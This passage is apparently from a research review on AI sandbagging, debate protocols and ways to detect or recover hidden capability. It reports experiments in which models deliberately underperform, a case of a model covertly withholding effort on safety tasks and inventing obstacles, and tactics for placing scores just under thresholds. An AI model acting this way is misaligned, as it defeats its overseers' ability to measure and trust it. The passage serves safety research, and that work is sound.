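Much of the remaining 57% came from Kimi's frequent suspicion that routine data questions weren't really a test of dangerous abilities, which led it to answer them honestly. When Kimi accepted the note in its written reasoning, it sandbagged about 95% of the time, compared with 6% when it expressed doubt. The researchers then trained it on fictional documents that described the evaluation as real and its consequences as serious. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it. Across six variants that changed the wording or the fictional company, sandbagging rose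 from 47% to 86%.

The experiment shows that a model with these instructions will usually fail the question that would take it over a limit, if it believes the limit is real. It doesn't show whether the model would answer ten questions correctly and then stop, because Haroen and colleagues scored single questions, not a full set of 20. Their note also explicitly told the model that it needed to score low on that question, so the model didn't have to infer this from the limit.

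Belief could matter outside the laboratory because developers publish their capability thresholds and explain what happens to models that reach them. Later models may train on those documents, which could make a real threshold as credible to them as the fictional one became to Kimi.

### Models trained to underperform

Training can make a model fail much more consistently than a prompt can. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* covers a study by researchers from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sandbag on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming tasks in response to instructions in its system prompt. The model then gave plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when those instructions were present. Another team tried to recover its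 full ability.

This model was built to fail as often as possible, so it would score far below a cutoff of 50. But a developer who wanted a score of 49 could in principle adjust the training until the model got it. The model wouldn't need to count its passes or know where the threshold was. The developer would then choose the distance, and the evaluators would have the same problem, because the measured score would still be far below the true one.

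### Being able to sandbag and tending to

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute critique research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. Their most important distinction here is between capability and propensity. Underperforming on instruction shows that a model is able to underperform, but gives little evidence about whether it would do so in other circumstances.

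Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, ran few controls and seldom considered more mundane explanations. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody calculated how often such a pair would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted him to make the right signs.

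A prompt that states a threshold and a penalty may be a similar cue. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which scoring above 50% would prevent a model from being deployed. They also gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. It scored lower with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompt didn't tell the model to fail, but it included the goal, the cutoff and the penalty, so the need to underperform was fairly obvious to infer.

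A model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of its answer, so a sentence there about the need to underperform can't establish why the model failed. *Lessons from a Chimp* cites experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to an exam question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but they acknowledged relying on the hint in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

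*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats the same sensitivity to cues as the danger. Earlier work relied on a single hand-written prompt for each model, but this study looked for contexts that made models more aware of an evaluation and its consequences. The models underperformed more as a result. On this account, a suitable context is enough to make a model sandbag, even without training in deception.

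Both positions can be right. An evaluator who wants the true score has the same problem whether the model is scheming or merely responding to a hint, because the gap between the measured and true scores is the same size. The explanation matters more for predicting what will happen in a real evaluation, where the prompt may not mention any penalty. A model that only responds to hints should then do its best, but a model with its own goal might recognise the test, infer the penalty and still underperform.

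The critique appeared in 2025, and later experiments have better controls. Haroen and colleagues compared the same questions with and without the note. In a separate experiment on honesty, they trained a model on documents about an unrelated subject to check that the training alone wasn't causing the misbehaviour. In their sandbagging experiment, the model was still acting on instructions, so the result is stronger evidence about capability than about propensity.

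### Underperformance that nobody asked for

Haroen and colleagues gave Kimi those instructions because they couldn't find a model that didn't need them. They surveyed 13 open-weight reasoning models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. Each model faced a threat, such as decommissioning, that it could avoid by misbehaving. None faked good behaviour because it thought someone was watching. Most either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved despite knowing they were being tested. The scenarios were simple and were not capability tests with a pass mark, and the survey didn't include the leading closed models.

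OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research ran on closed models in 2025. They built simulated settings and looked for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found problematic behaviour in several frontier models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. However, covert action is a much broader category than sandbagging, because a model can distort information without lowering a test score.

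Developers also search the records of their own capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model check them for sandbagging and refusals. The transcripts came from the final model and two partly trained versions. Anthropic doesn't assume that a model would always mention sandbagging in its reasoning, but thinks it unlikely that one would sandbag without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true, and expects it to fail when it matters most. Transformer, a news publication, reported that OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to catch the model if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

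The most detailed account of unprompted underperformance in a frontier model also concerns Astra. OpenAI published it on 4 November 2026, after its researchers complained that the model was hindering their safety work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

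OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. It scored Astra's work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

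Open refusals explain little of the difference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed those refusals. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the sessions in which Astra's reasoning included an intention to secretly withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every session with even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

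OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstructing safety research. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had earlier said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. After the investigation, he said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation was that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation, but OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

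The habit seems to have developed during training. According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that graders give its work. In some tests, one of the graders scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full effort, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause. General measures of good behaviour hadn't revealed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had rated the model as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

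Astra's underperformance doesn't fit the payoff example, because Astra had no cutoff to stay below. It could still affect a judgment about a threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities ask a model to do things that may seem at least as dubious as safety research, so the same caution might lower its scores on them, although the paired tests didn't examine this. Going from 16% to 10% means losing three eighths of the work. In the running example, the same proportional loss would take a model that can do 78 tasks down to about 49, so it would narrowly miss the threshold without aiming to.

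## The view that instability made by a dishonest debater costs usefulness, not safety

A dishonest debater can create a near miss by resting a claim on subclaims that nobody can check, much as a model under test can create one by failing tasks it could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that a debater gains nothing on average from such an argument, rather than trying to prevent it. They accept that some honest debaters will go unrewarded as a result.

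### One debate from start to finish

In earlier forms of debate, a debater who distrusted an argument had to identify the wrong subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, the prover picks the subclaim to examine, and the estimator only has to give sensible probabilities. Whether lying is worthwhile depends on how the debaters are rewarded.

Suppose the agreed rule is that a drug works if at least five of nine trials favour it, and six do. Two wrong results would reverse the verdict, so rho is 6/2, or 3. Suppose also that each trial's result depends in the same way on data from nine hospitals, so the prover splits a claim twice before a human checks anything.

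The prover first answers that the drug works, and the estimator gives a probability that this is true. A dishonest estimator might say 10%. The protocol then draws a yes or a no at random, with a 10% chance of yes, and gives the prover a reward of 1/27 if the draw matches its answer.

In the first round, the prover bets on whether the estimator's 10% is too low, too high or about right. Here it bets that 10% is too low and lists the nine trials as subclaims. The estimator gives a probability that each trial favours the drug. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a yes or a no for each trial, then applies the five-of-nine rule to the draws. The result is 1 if the rule counts the drug as working and 0 if not. The prover receives one ninth of the difference between this result and the 10% figure. If it had bet that 10% was too high, it would have lost that amount instead.

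The draws come from the estimator's own numbers, so this reward measures whether those numbers are inconsistent with each other. If the estimator's probabilities for the trials are correct, the result is 1 and the prover gains 0.9/9, or 0.1. If they instead imply the same 10% chance that the drug works, the prover gains nothing on average.

The prover then chooses one trial. The second round repeats the process with that trial's nine hospitals, and the payment is a third of the difference. Finally, the prover chooses one hospital's data for the human judge to check. The prover has to supply the underlying evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to what has already happened. The payment is now the full difference between the judge's answer and the estimator's last probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains at each stage.

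The payments triple from stage to stage because, with a rho of 3, the estimator can shrink its error by at most a factor of 3 each time. To stay consistent with its 10% figure, it has to be wrong by at least 30 percentage points about one of the trials. If it tells the truth about that trial's hospitals, the prover gains 0.3/3, or 0.1. If it keeps lying, it must be wrong by at least 10 points about one of the hospitals, and it loses 0.1 when a human checks. The estimator therefore loses at least 0.1 wherever it stops lying, but the lie saved it only 0.9/27, or about 0.03, at the start.

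### The two halves of Theorem 6.1

The paper's main theorem generalises this example. Let d be the number of rounds in which the prover splits a claim (2 in the drug debate). The first payment is 1/rho^(d+1), and each later payment is rho times the one before.

Completeness means that an honest prover can win. It requires a rho-stable decomposition and a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly. The prover can then expect to earn at least 1/rho^(d+1), regardless of the estimator's behavior or computing power. In the drug debate this is 1/27, or about 0.037.

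Soundness means that a dishonest prover gains nothing on average, and it doesn't require stability. For any prover strategy, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to 1/rho^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small allowance, eta. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most 60% of the honest reward plus eta, and one that is always wrong can earn at most eta.

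Developers could also tell when training had failed. If the debaters couldn't find stable arguments, or couldn't answer their own subclaims, the prover's average reward would fall below a level developers could calculate in advance.

One weakness of the soundness half is that its proof shows a suitable estimator exists, but not how to obtain one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take an exponential amount of computation. Developers would instead have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator of similar quality.

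The guarantee also holds only on average. A prover that lies about one question in 10,000 loses only about one ten-thousandth of its reward. That rate of lying may be acceptable when a developer trains a model on millions of questions, but the guarantee helps little if the one lie is about whether to release a dangerous model.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest prover's most obvious tactic is an obfuscated argument. In the factoring example, it could defend its false claim by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor. Suppose exactly one range does, and neither debater knows which.

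The estimator can give consistent probabilities without finding the flaw. It can assign the main claim a probability of zero and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, because exactly one of the ten subclaims is false.

The prover now has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. If it picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. Betting that 90% is too high doesn't help either. Splitting the range again makes the likely gain smaller still, because the estimate will be 99% and usually off by only one point.

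This depends on the prover knowing no more than the estimator. A prover that had secretly created the number by multiplying two primes would know which range to avoid, and could collect 0.1 every time. The theorem deals with this by letting the estimator use the prover's own strategy in its calculations. In training, that would roughly mean using two copies of the same model and giving neither private information. It's much less clear that soundness would hold in practice for an estimator facing a stronger prover that it couldn't consult.

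The final check also measures both debaters against human judgment. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, the protocol rewards a prover for agreeing with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

### Small errors that hide a large one

Instability can also help a dishonest estimator. In an earlier example, an estimator denied a true claim by giving each of its ten true subclaims a 90% chance. In the factoring debate, the same numbers were an honest expression of doubt.

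The rewards do differ between the two cases. The honest prover can pick any subclaim, bet that 90% is too low and gain 0.1 for certain, while the dishonest prover in the factoring debate gains nothing on average. But the difference falls to 0.01 after a second split into ten and to 0.001 after a third, so a protocol that accepts fragile arguments has to rely on a very small difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers.

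The loss of usefulness is large near a threshold. In the running example, rho is 6 for a model that can do 40 tasks and 51 for one that can do 49. With two rounds at the same rho, the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls from 1/216 to 1/132,651. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal is inversely proportional to this reward, so about 600 times as many would be needed. The estimator must also be more precise, because eta is useful only if it is smaller than the reward. The estimator's size grows with the inverse square of eta, which makes it roughly 380,000 times larger.

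Developers could instead set the protocol for a rho of 6 and accept that it will fail on harder cases. For the model that can do 49 tasks, a dishonest estimator could then deny the true verdict completely and, if the second round were just as unstable, give the prover a reward as low as 1/2,601. An honest estimator would give it 1/216, about twelve times as much. The truthful prover's reward would therefore look like that of a prover whose argument had failed.

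These figures treat the 100 tasks as subclaims in a single round only for illustration. The estimator in the proof has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, and its size grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^90 for 100, which is far more than any computer could handle. A real debate would have to divide the tasks into small groups over several rounds, and each additional round multiplies the payments by 1/rho.

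### Evidence that only looks independent

If a question lacks a stable argument, debaters might be able to make one by collecting more evidence. Theorem 8.3 in the June 2025 version of the paper included a method for this. The new argument replaces each single human judgment in the original with a majority vote among many independent pieces of evidence for the same point. The approach goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

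Voting works very well if the pieces are independent, because small errors in them then hardly affect the conclusion. If each piece is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of 11 will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 only about once in 700,000 cases.

But suppose all 21 pieces rely on the same database, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece is still right 90% of the time, but the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces the prover adds.

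Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that once debaters use this method, safety depends on the pieces of evidence being independent, and that nobody can establish independence by asking the human judge more questions about the individual pieces. Independence matters because voting replaces the original question with whether most of the evidence supports the claim. The debate can correctly establish that it does, and the claim can still be false because the evidence shares a mistake. Soundness doesn't help then, because the estimator has no lie to expose.

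*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the unreviewed note mentioned earlier, tries to measure the damage. Its limit of 100 independent pieces of evidence follows from a standard formula, by which N pieces whose errors have a correlation of c are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 91.

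The arithmetic is right, but the limit of 100 understates the danger to a majority vote. It describes how much the share of wrong pieces varies, not how often that share passes one half, which is when the vote fails. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 100 independent pieces would practically never be wrong. The note also uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average. With the same error rate and a correlation of 0.01, that inequality allows a majority of even unlimited evidence to be wrong up to about 0.56% of the time.

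In the note's main example, a blind spot makes every piece fail together, which is a more extreme case with a correlation of 1. A judge who compared two of the pieces over many past questions would soon notice that they always failed together. The author suggests a similar defence, in which auditors estimate the correlation from a prover's past debates and stop trusting its votes if the possible error is too high. A prover could defeat this by using honest evidence until the auditors trusted it. A single blind spot could also affect several parts of a debate, especially if one model, or a family of similar models, produced all the evidence.

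The July 2026 version of the paper leaves out the voting method. Its definition of rho already allows errors to coincide in the worst possible pattern, so a prover can't make an argument look stable by claiming that its evidence is independent. The rule for combining the evidence may still be a bad one. If six of nine trials favour a drug because they all used the same misleading measure of recovery, the five-of-nine rule gives the wrong answer even if the debaters describe every trial accurately, and someone outside the debate has to notice the shared flaw.

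### Letting a debater reject a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an October 2026 paper co-written by Brown-Cohen, includes an explicit rule for rejecting unstable arguments. The first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and answers all of them. If the second debater shows that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims affect the verdict, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can check it.

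Suppose the first debater claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. If it says that 66 papers do and the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those answers must be lies. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of choosing a lie, even without knowing which papers are weak. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie could be enough, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. But the opponent can reject the argument because changing one answer would reverse a majority of 50 out of 99.

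The rule uses the answers that the debater gives, so a dishonest debater can make a false claim look stable only by telling more lies, and each additional lie makes the debater easier to catch. An honest debater whose true claim rests on 50 papers out of 99 can't widen that margin by lying, so it loses.

The new protocol improves on the earlier one in two ways. First, its soundness holds for each question, so a prover can't save its lies for the few questions that matter most. Second, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best reply depends on the prover's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

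If the first debater's answer is wrong, one run of the new protocol catches it with probability at least 1/rho^d. Repeating the debate raises this probability. The table applies both protocols to the running example, assuming two rounds with the same rho.

| Tasks the model can do | Rho of "below 50" | Honest prover's guaranteed reward in prover-estimator debate | Repeats of the new protocol for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
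|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 1/19 | 31 |
| 40 | 6 | 1/216 | 164 |
| 45 | 11 | 1/1,331 | 555 |
| 49 | 51 | 1/132,651 | 11,976 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that other protocols can't avoid needing this many human answers if they treat human judgment as a black box, which they can question but not look inside. If the bottom-level questions are all different, any protocol that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 times rho^d human answers. With two rounds (d = 2), that is 33 answers at a rho of 6 and 2,341 at a rho of 51. A better protocol would have to use some known structure in how people judge, and according to the paper, it is implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a program.

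An older method, doubly-efficient debate, has a similar drawback. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the version for human judgments that vary at random, in which a number K limits how strongly the final answer can respond to small changes in those judgments. If the debaters disagree about a step, the number of judgments the verifier has to sample grows with the square of K, so an argument twice as sensitive needs four times as many.

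### When rejection is the dangerous outcome

Soundness protects against accepting a false claim. The theorems don't cover whether this makes a decision about an AI model safe. That depends on which claim the debaters are arguing about and what happens if nobody can prove it.

A model that can do exactly 50 of the 100 tasks reaches the threshold and should be restricted. The claim that it does so is true but has a rho of 50, and a protocol set for a rho of 6 doesn't guarantee that an honest prover will win. The model may therefore be released if the rule is to release models unless someone proves they are dangerous. Failing to prove that the model reaches the threshold does no harm if the rule is to restrict models unless someone proves they are safe. But this second rule will hold back a model that can do only 49 tasks, because the true claim that it falls below the threshold is just as hard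 to prove.

Under the first rule, instability can reduce safety as well as usefulness. An estimator that wants the model released can block a true claim of danger by making a small error about each of 50 tasks, without persuading anyone that the model is harmless. The prover then can't collect enough reward to establish the claim, so the model is released. The protocol has still worked as designed, since nobody has gained from a false claim by the prover.

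The same problem arises if people record a model as "not dangerous" because the claim that it is dangerous was rejected. The second debater can win by showing that the argument for a claim is too sensitive, which doesn't show that the claim is false. The opposite claim may be equally hard to prove, as it is for models that can do 49 or 50 tasks.

The wording of the claim can reduce the problem. A prover can show that a model can do at least one dangerous task by pointing to one, but there is no similarly simple way to show that it can do at least 50 when the count is close. Hidden abilities are a different problem. If a model can do 70 tasks but shows only 49, a stable argument exists that it is over the threshold, but an honest prover can use that argument only if the prover knows what the model is hiding.

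### How rare unstable questions have to be

Theorem 6.1 describes what each debater can achieve. Theorem 6.2 describes where training should lead if the prover settles on its best strategy and the estimator always responds well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will then answer most questions correctly, but this result does require stability, because without it the prover would have no incentive to be honest.

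The condition is strict. If the error parameter is 0.05, rho is 4 and there are two rounds, unstable questions must make up less than 0.05/64 of the total, or under 0.08%. The same limit applies to questions with subclaims that the prover can't answer. When these conditions hold, the proof guarantees only that fewer than 25% of the prover's answers are wrong, which is five times the error parameter. Lowering that bound to 1% would require an error parameter of 0.002, and unstable questions could then make up only about 0.003% of the total.

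Threshold questions could easily exceed this limit. In the running example, the verdict has a rho above 4 for any model that can do between 34 and 65 tasks. If models' abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 tasks, nearly a third of these questions would be unstable. Setting rho at 51 would make them all stable, but it would also shrink the reward to 1/132,651 again.

A model can make more questions unstable if it controls some of the facts that the debaters argue about. Suppose the debates are about which tasks each model passed in its tests, and all the questions are stable at first. If one model in a thousand deliberately scored 49, 0.1% of the questions would be unstable, which is over the limit. A model that writes software could also create unstable questions by producing code so tangled that nobody could give a stable argument that it works.

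Soundness still holds, because its proof covers any set of questions and any way of breaking them down. A good estimator can still deny a lying prover its reward on average. But the proof that training will lead to correct answers no longer applies. Training wouldn't necessarily produce dishonest answers, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient for honesty to win but may not be necessary.

### Attempts to train the debaters

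These results are all mathematical, and the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator together went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) started both debaters from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. The debates were about questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages often several thousand words long. Larger language models stood in for the human judge and decided the final subclaim by majority vote.

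Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates, to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and updated the prover after every fifth batch. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear improvement. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model.

A sample transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows some of what went wrong. The estimator's guesses were near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

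Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in prover-estimator debate may favour honesty without giving models a signal they can learn from. They consider this a structural problem and not just one of scale, but their experiment can't separate the two because the models were small, the debates were short, and the judge's answers were noisy. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou found that the debaters failed to learn under ordinary conditions, but they didn't construct arguments with hidden flaws to test how the protocol handles deliberate obfuscation.

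Their result still matters for safety, because soundness depends on a good estimator. Suppose an estimator assigns 50% to everything. A dishonest prover could defend a false claim, pick any subclaim it knows to be true, bet that 50% is too low and collect 0.5 at the final check. In the drug example, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 0.037.

Newer work with stronger models is more encouraging about debate in general. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics problems, debate helped more, as long as the judge was above a certain level of ability. One successful pairing used Claude Opus 4.6 for the debaters and Opus 4.5 for the judge. A comparison with consultancy can show that an opponent is useful, but not whether the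 opponent can cope with a flaw that neither side can find.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes experiments in which one model defends an answer and another questions it, so that users can decide which answers to trust. The method relies on the first model honestly defending its best answer, and the paper warns that a strategic model could defeat the signal or even reverse it. Obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes and Christiano's debates between people, although no one had set out to study them. A test with capable models might therefore not need to train a debater to produce them. It could start by rewarding debaters for winning and checking whether such arguments appear.

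## Whether hidden ability can be detected or recovered

The sandbagging model in the earlier example can do 70 of the 100 tasks but deliberately fails 21 of them to score 49. If evaluators could get it to complete all 70, its score would reflect how far its ability really is from the threshold. The model would then gain nothing by aiming for 49, and a score near the threshold would again indicate an ability near the threshold.

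Evaluators would need to recover only one of this model's 21 hidden tasks, about 5%, to put it over the threshold. If it had scored 20, they would have to recover 30 of its 50 hidden tasks, or 60%. Imperfect methods therefore work best against a model that stops just short of the threshold. But a small increase in score can also put an honest model with a true score of 49 over the threshold, so evaluators need to know how their methods affect honest models.

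Detection means establishing whether a model is sandbagging, and recovery means finding out what it can do. Applying a threshold rule mainly requires recovery, because the model's ability matters whatever the reason for its low score. Detection is also harder in one respect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a detection method must avoid flagging honest models, whereas a recovery method only has to make sure no model is left underperforming.

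### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested both detection and recovery in a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team, which didn't know how the red team had made the models, had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tests, and Oak did so only on a set of hacking exercises. Each had a password that restored its full ability, which let the red team prove the ability was there. The other three were not sandbagging but had features that might mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so its size made it look more capable than it was.

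In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly, as deliberately underperforming. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was also deliberately underperforming. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples. It then correctly identified Cedar as underperforming and Maple as honest, but it wrongly cleared Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew, which were honest.

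By the end, the blue team suspected one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three honest models. If 5% of models were sandbagging and these rates held, a suspected model would have about a 4% chance of being a sandbagger, slightly less than a model picked at random. Five models are far too few to estimate such rates, but the blue team clearly didn't have a reliable test.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. On a question about the number of musical instruments in a list, Cedar miscounted in much the same way as the small model it imitated. Baobab was honest but came under suspicion, partly because of its score. An AI agent that the blue team used to compare transcripts flagged Baobab's 49.9% on a set of difficult science questions as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%, although nothing in the game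 depended on a score of 50%.

Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

Asking a model directly has a similar weakness. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports asking several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three, including one about sandbagging on hacking exercises when it has tools. A smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six, while three models from other families made no such errors. The red team had built both Cedar and Oak from Llama 3.3 70B, so a yes from either would have been weak evidence of sandbagging.

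The most successful method in the first phase used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. They correctly pointed to Cedar across many tests. But the double negatives caused false positives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically. A model that had to work out for itself when and how to fail might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal this, or harder, because it might adapt to the evaluators' methods.

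### Scores below chance

Scoring below chance could also reveal that a model is sandbagging, as in the clinical tests mentioned earlier. Jon-Paul Cacioli adapted those tests in *Below-Chance Blindness*, and none of the small models he tested scored significantly below chance. His questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of Cacioli's three models could avoid right answers when he told them to pick the least likely answer, and their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3%. A less specific instruction to underperform didn't make them use this ability.

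A model that could avoid right answers perfectly would still pass this test if it aimed for 49 out of 100. With four options per question, guessing gives an average of 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A score of 14 or lower would be suspicious, because guessing scores that low less than 1% of the time. A score of 49 is well above chance and could be innocent, since a model that could answer only 32 questions and guessed on the other 68 would also average 49.

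The 21 questions that the model deliberately failed would look suspicious if scored separately, because random guessing would get all 21 wrong only about 0.2% of the time. But to pick out those questions, evaluators would have to know which answers the model was hiding. Hacking exercises and other open-ended tasks have no answer options, so the chance score is close to zero and a model can't score meaningfully below it.

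A test for below-chance scores could still catch a model that lowers its accuracy too far. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, prompted frontier models to answer four-option questions at a chosen fraction of their usual accuracy. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% when asked for 60% of its usual accuracy, 22% when asked for 40%, and 1.2% when asked for 20%. Guessing would average 25%, so it could explain the 22% score but not the 1.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13% when asked for 40%, which is also too low for guessing.

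Gan and colleagues also trained a small open model to underperform by an adjustable amount. On held-out questions from the same test, it missed its targets by an average of 1.9 points. When the target was 54%, for example, it scored 56%. It never scored much below chance (25%), so checking for below-chance scores would not have revealed the underperformance. A developer could use this method to place a model just under a known threshold. But the same settings missed by an average of 14 points on other tests, so hitting the threshold on an unfamiliar test would be much harder.

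### Patterns in the wrong answers

A model can control its score and still produce an unnatural pattern of errors. In Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Llama 3 8B chose option E for 51% of questions when the prompt told it to underperform. After Cacioli shuffled the options, it still chose E 50% of the time. It scored 72% on questions where the right answer was E and 4% where it was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

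Evaluators could look for this pattern without access to the model's internals. But only one of the three models Cacioli tested showed it, he used only one explicit instruction to sandbag, and he didn't measure how often honest models would trigger a false alarm under other kinds of pressure. A more capable model could also spread its wrong answers more naturally.

The adjustable model had a similar weakness. When Gan and colleagues set it to match the accuracy of a naturally weaker model, it chose its most common answer letter 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the weaker model. It also failed too many easy questions and got too many hard ones right. These signs are useful near a threshold because they don't depend on a very low score. However, people who classified the two models' mistakes by type found the same mix in both, and an adversary who knew about the letter check could defeat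 it.

Gan and colleagues also used the letter bias to recover some of the hidden ability. They estimated how strongly the model favoured its preferred letter and subtracted that preference on other questions. The model's accuracy rose from 53% to 73%, a little over halfway back to its normal 90%.

Another proposal uses a model's behaviour over time. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) starts from an idealised agent that must balance performance against survival, and derives a statistical test from that agent's choices. The test needs no access to the model's internals, but Cacioli notes that nobody had tried it on real models.

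### Training on a single correct answer

Recovery worked much better than detection in the auditing game. For each test, the blue team chose a task the model had struggled with and trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. After this training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

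The same training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The small model that the blue team used as an honest reference also gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

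A rise in score is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and its size can be misleading. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain can't have come from ability the password would have unlocked. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which tends to exaggerate gains even when a model has learned nothing useful.

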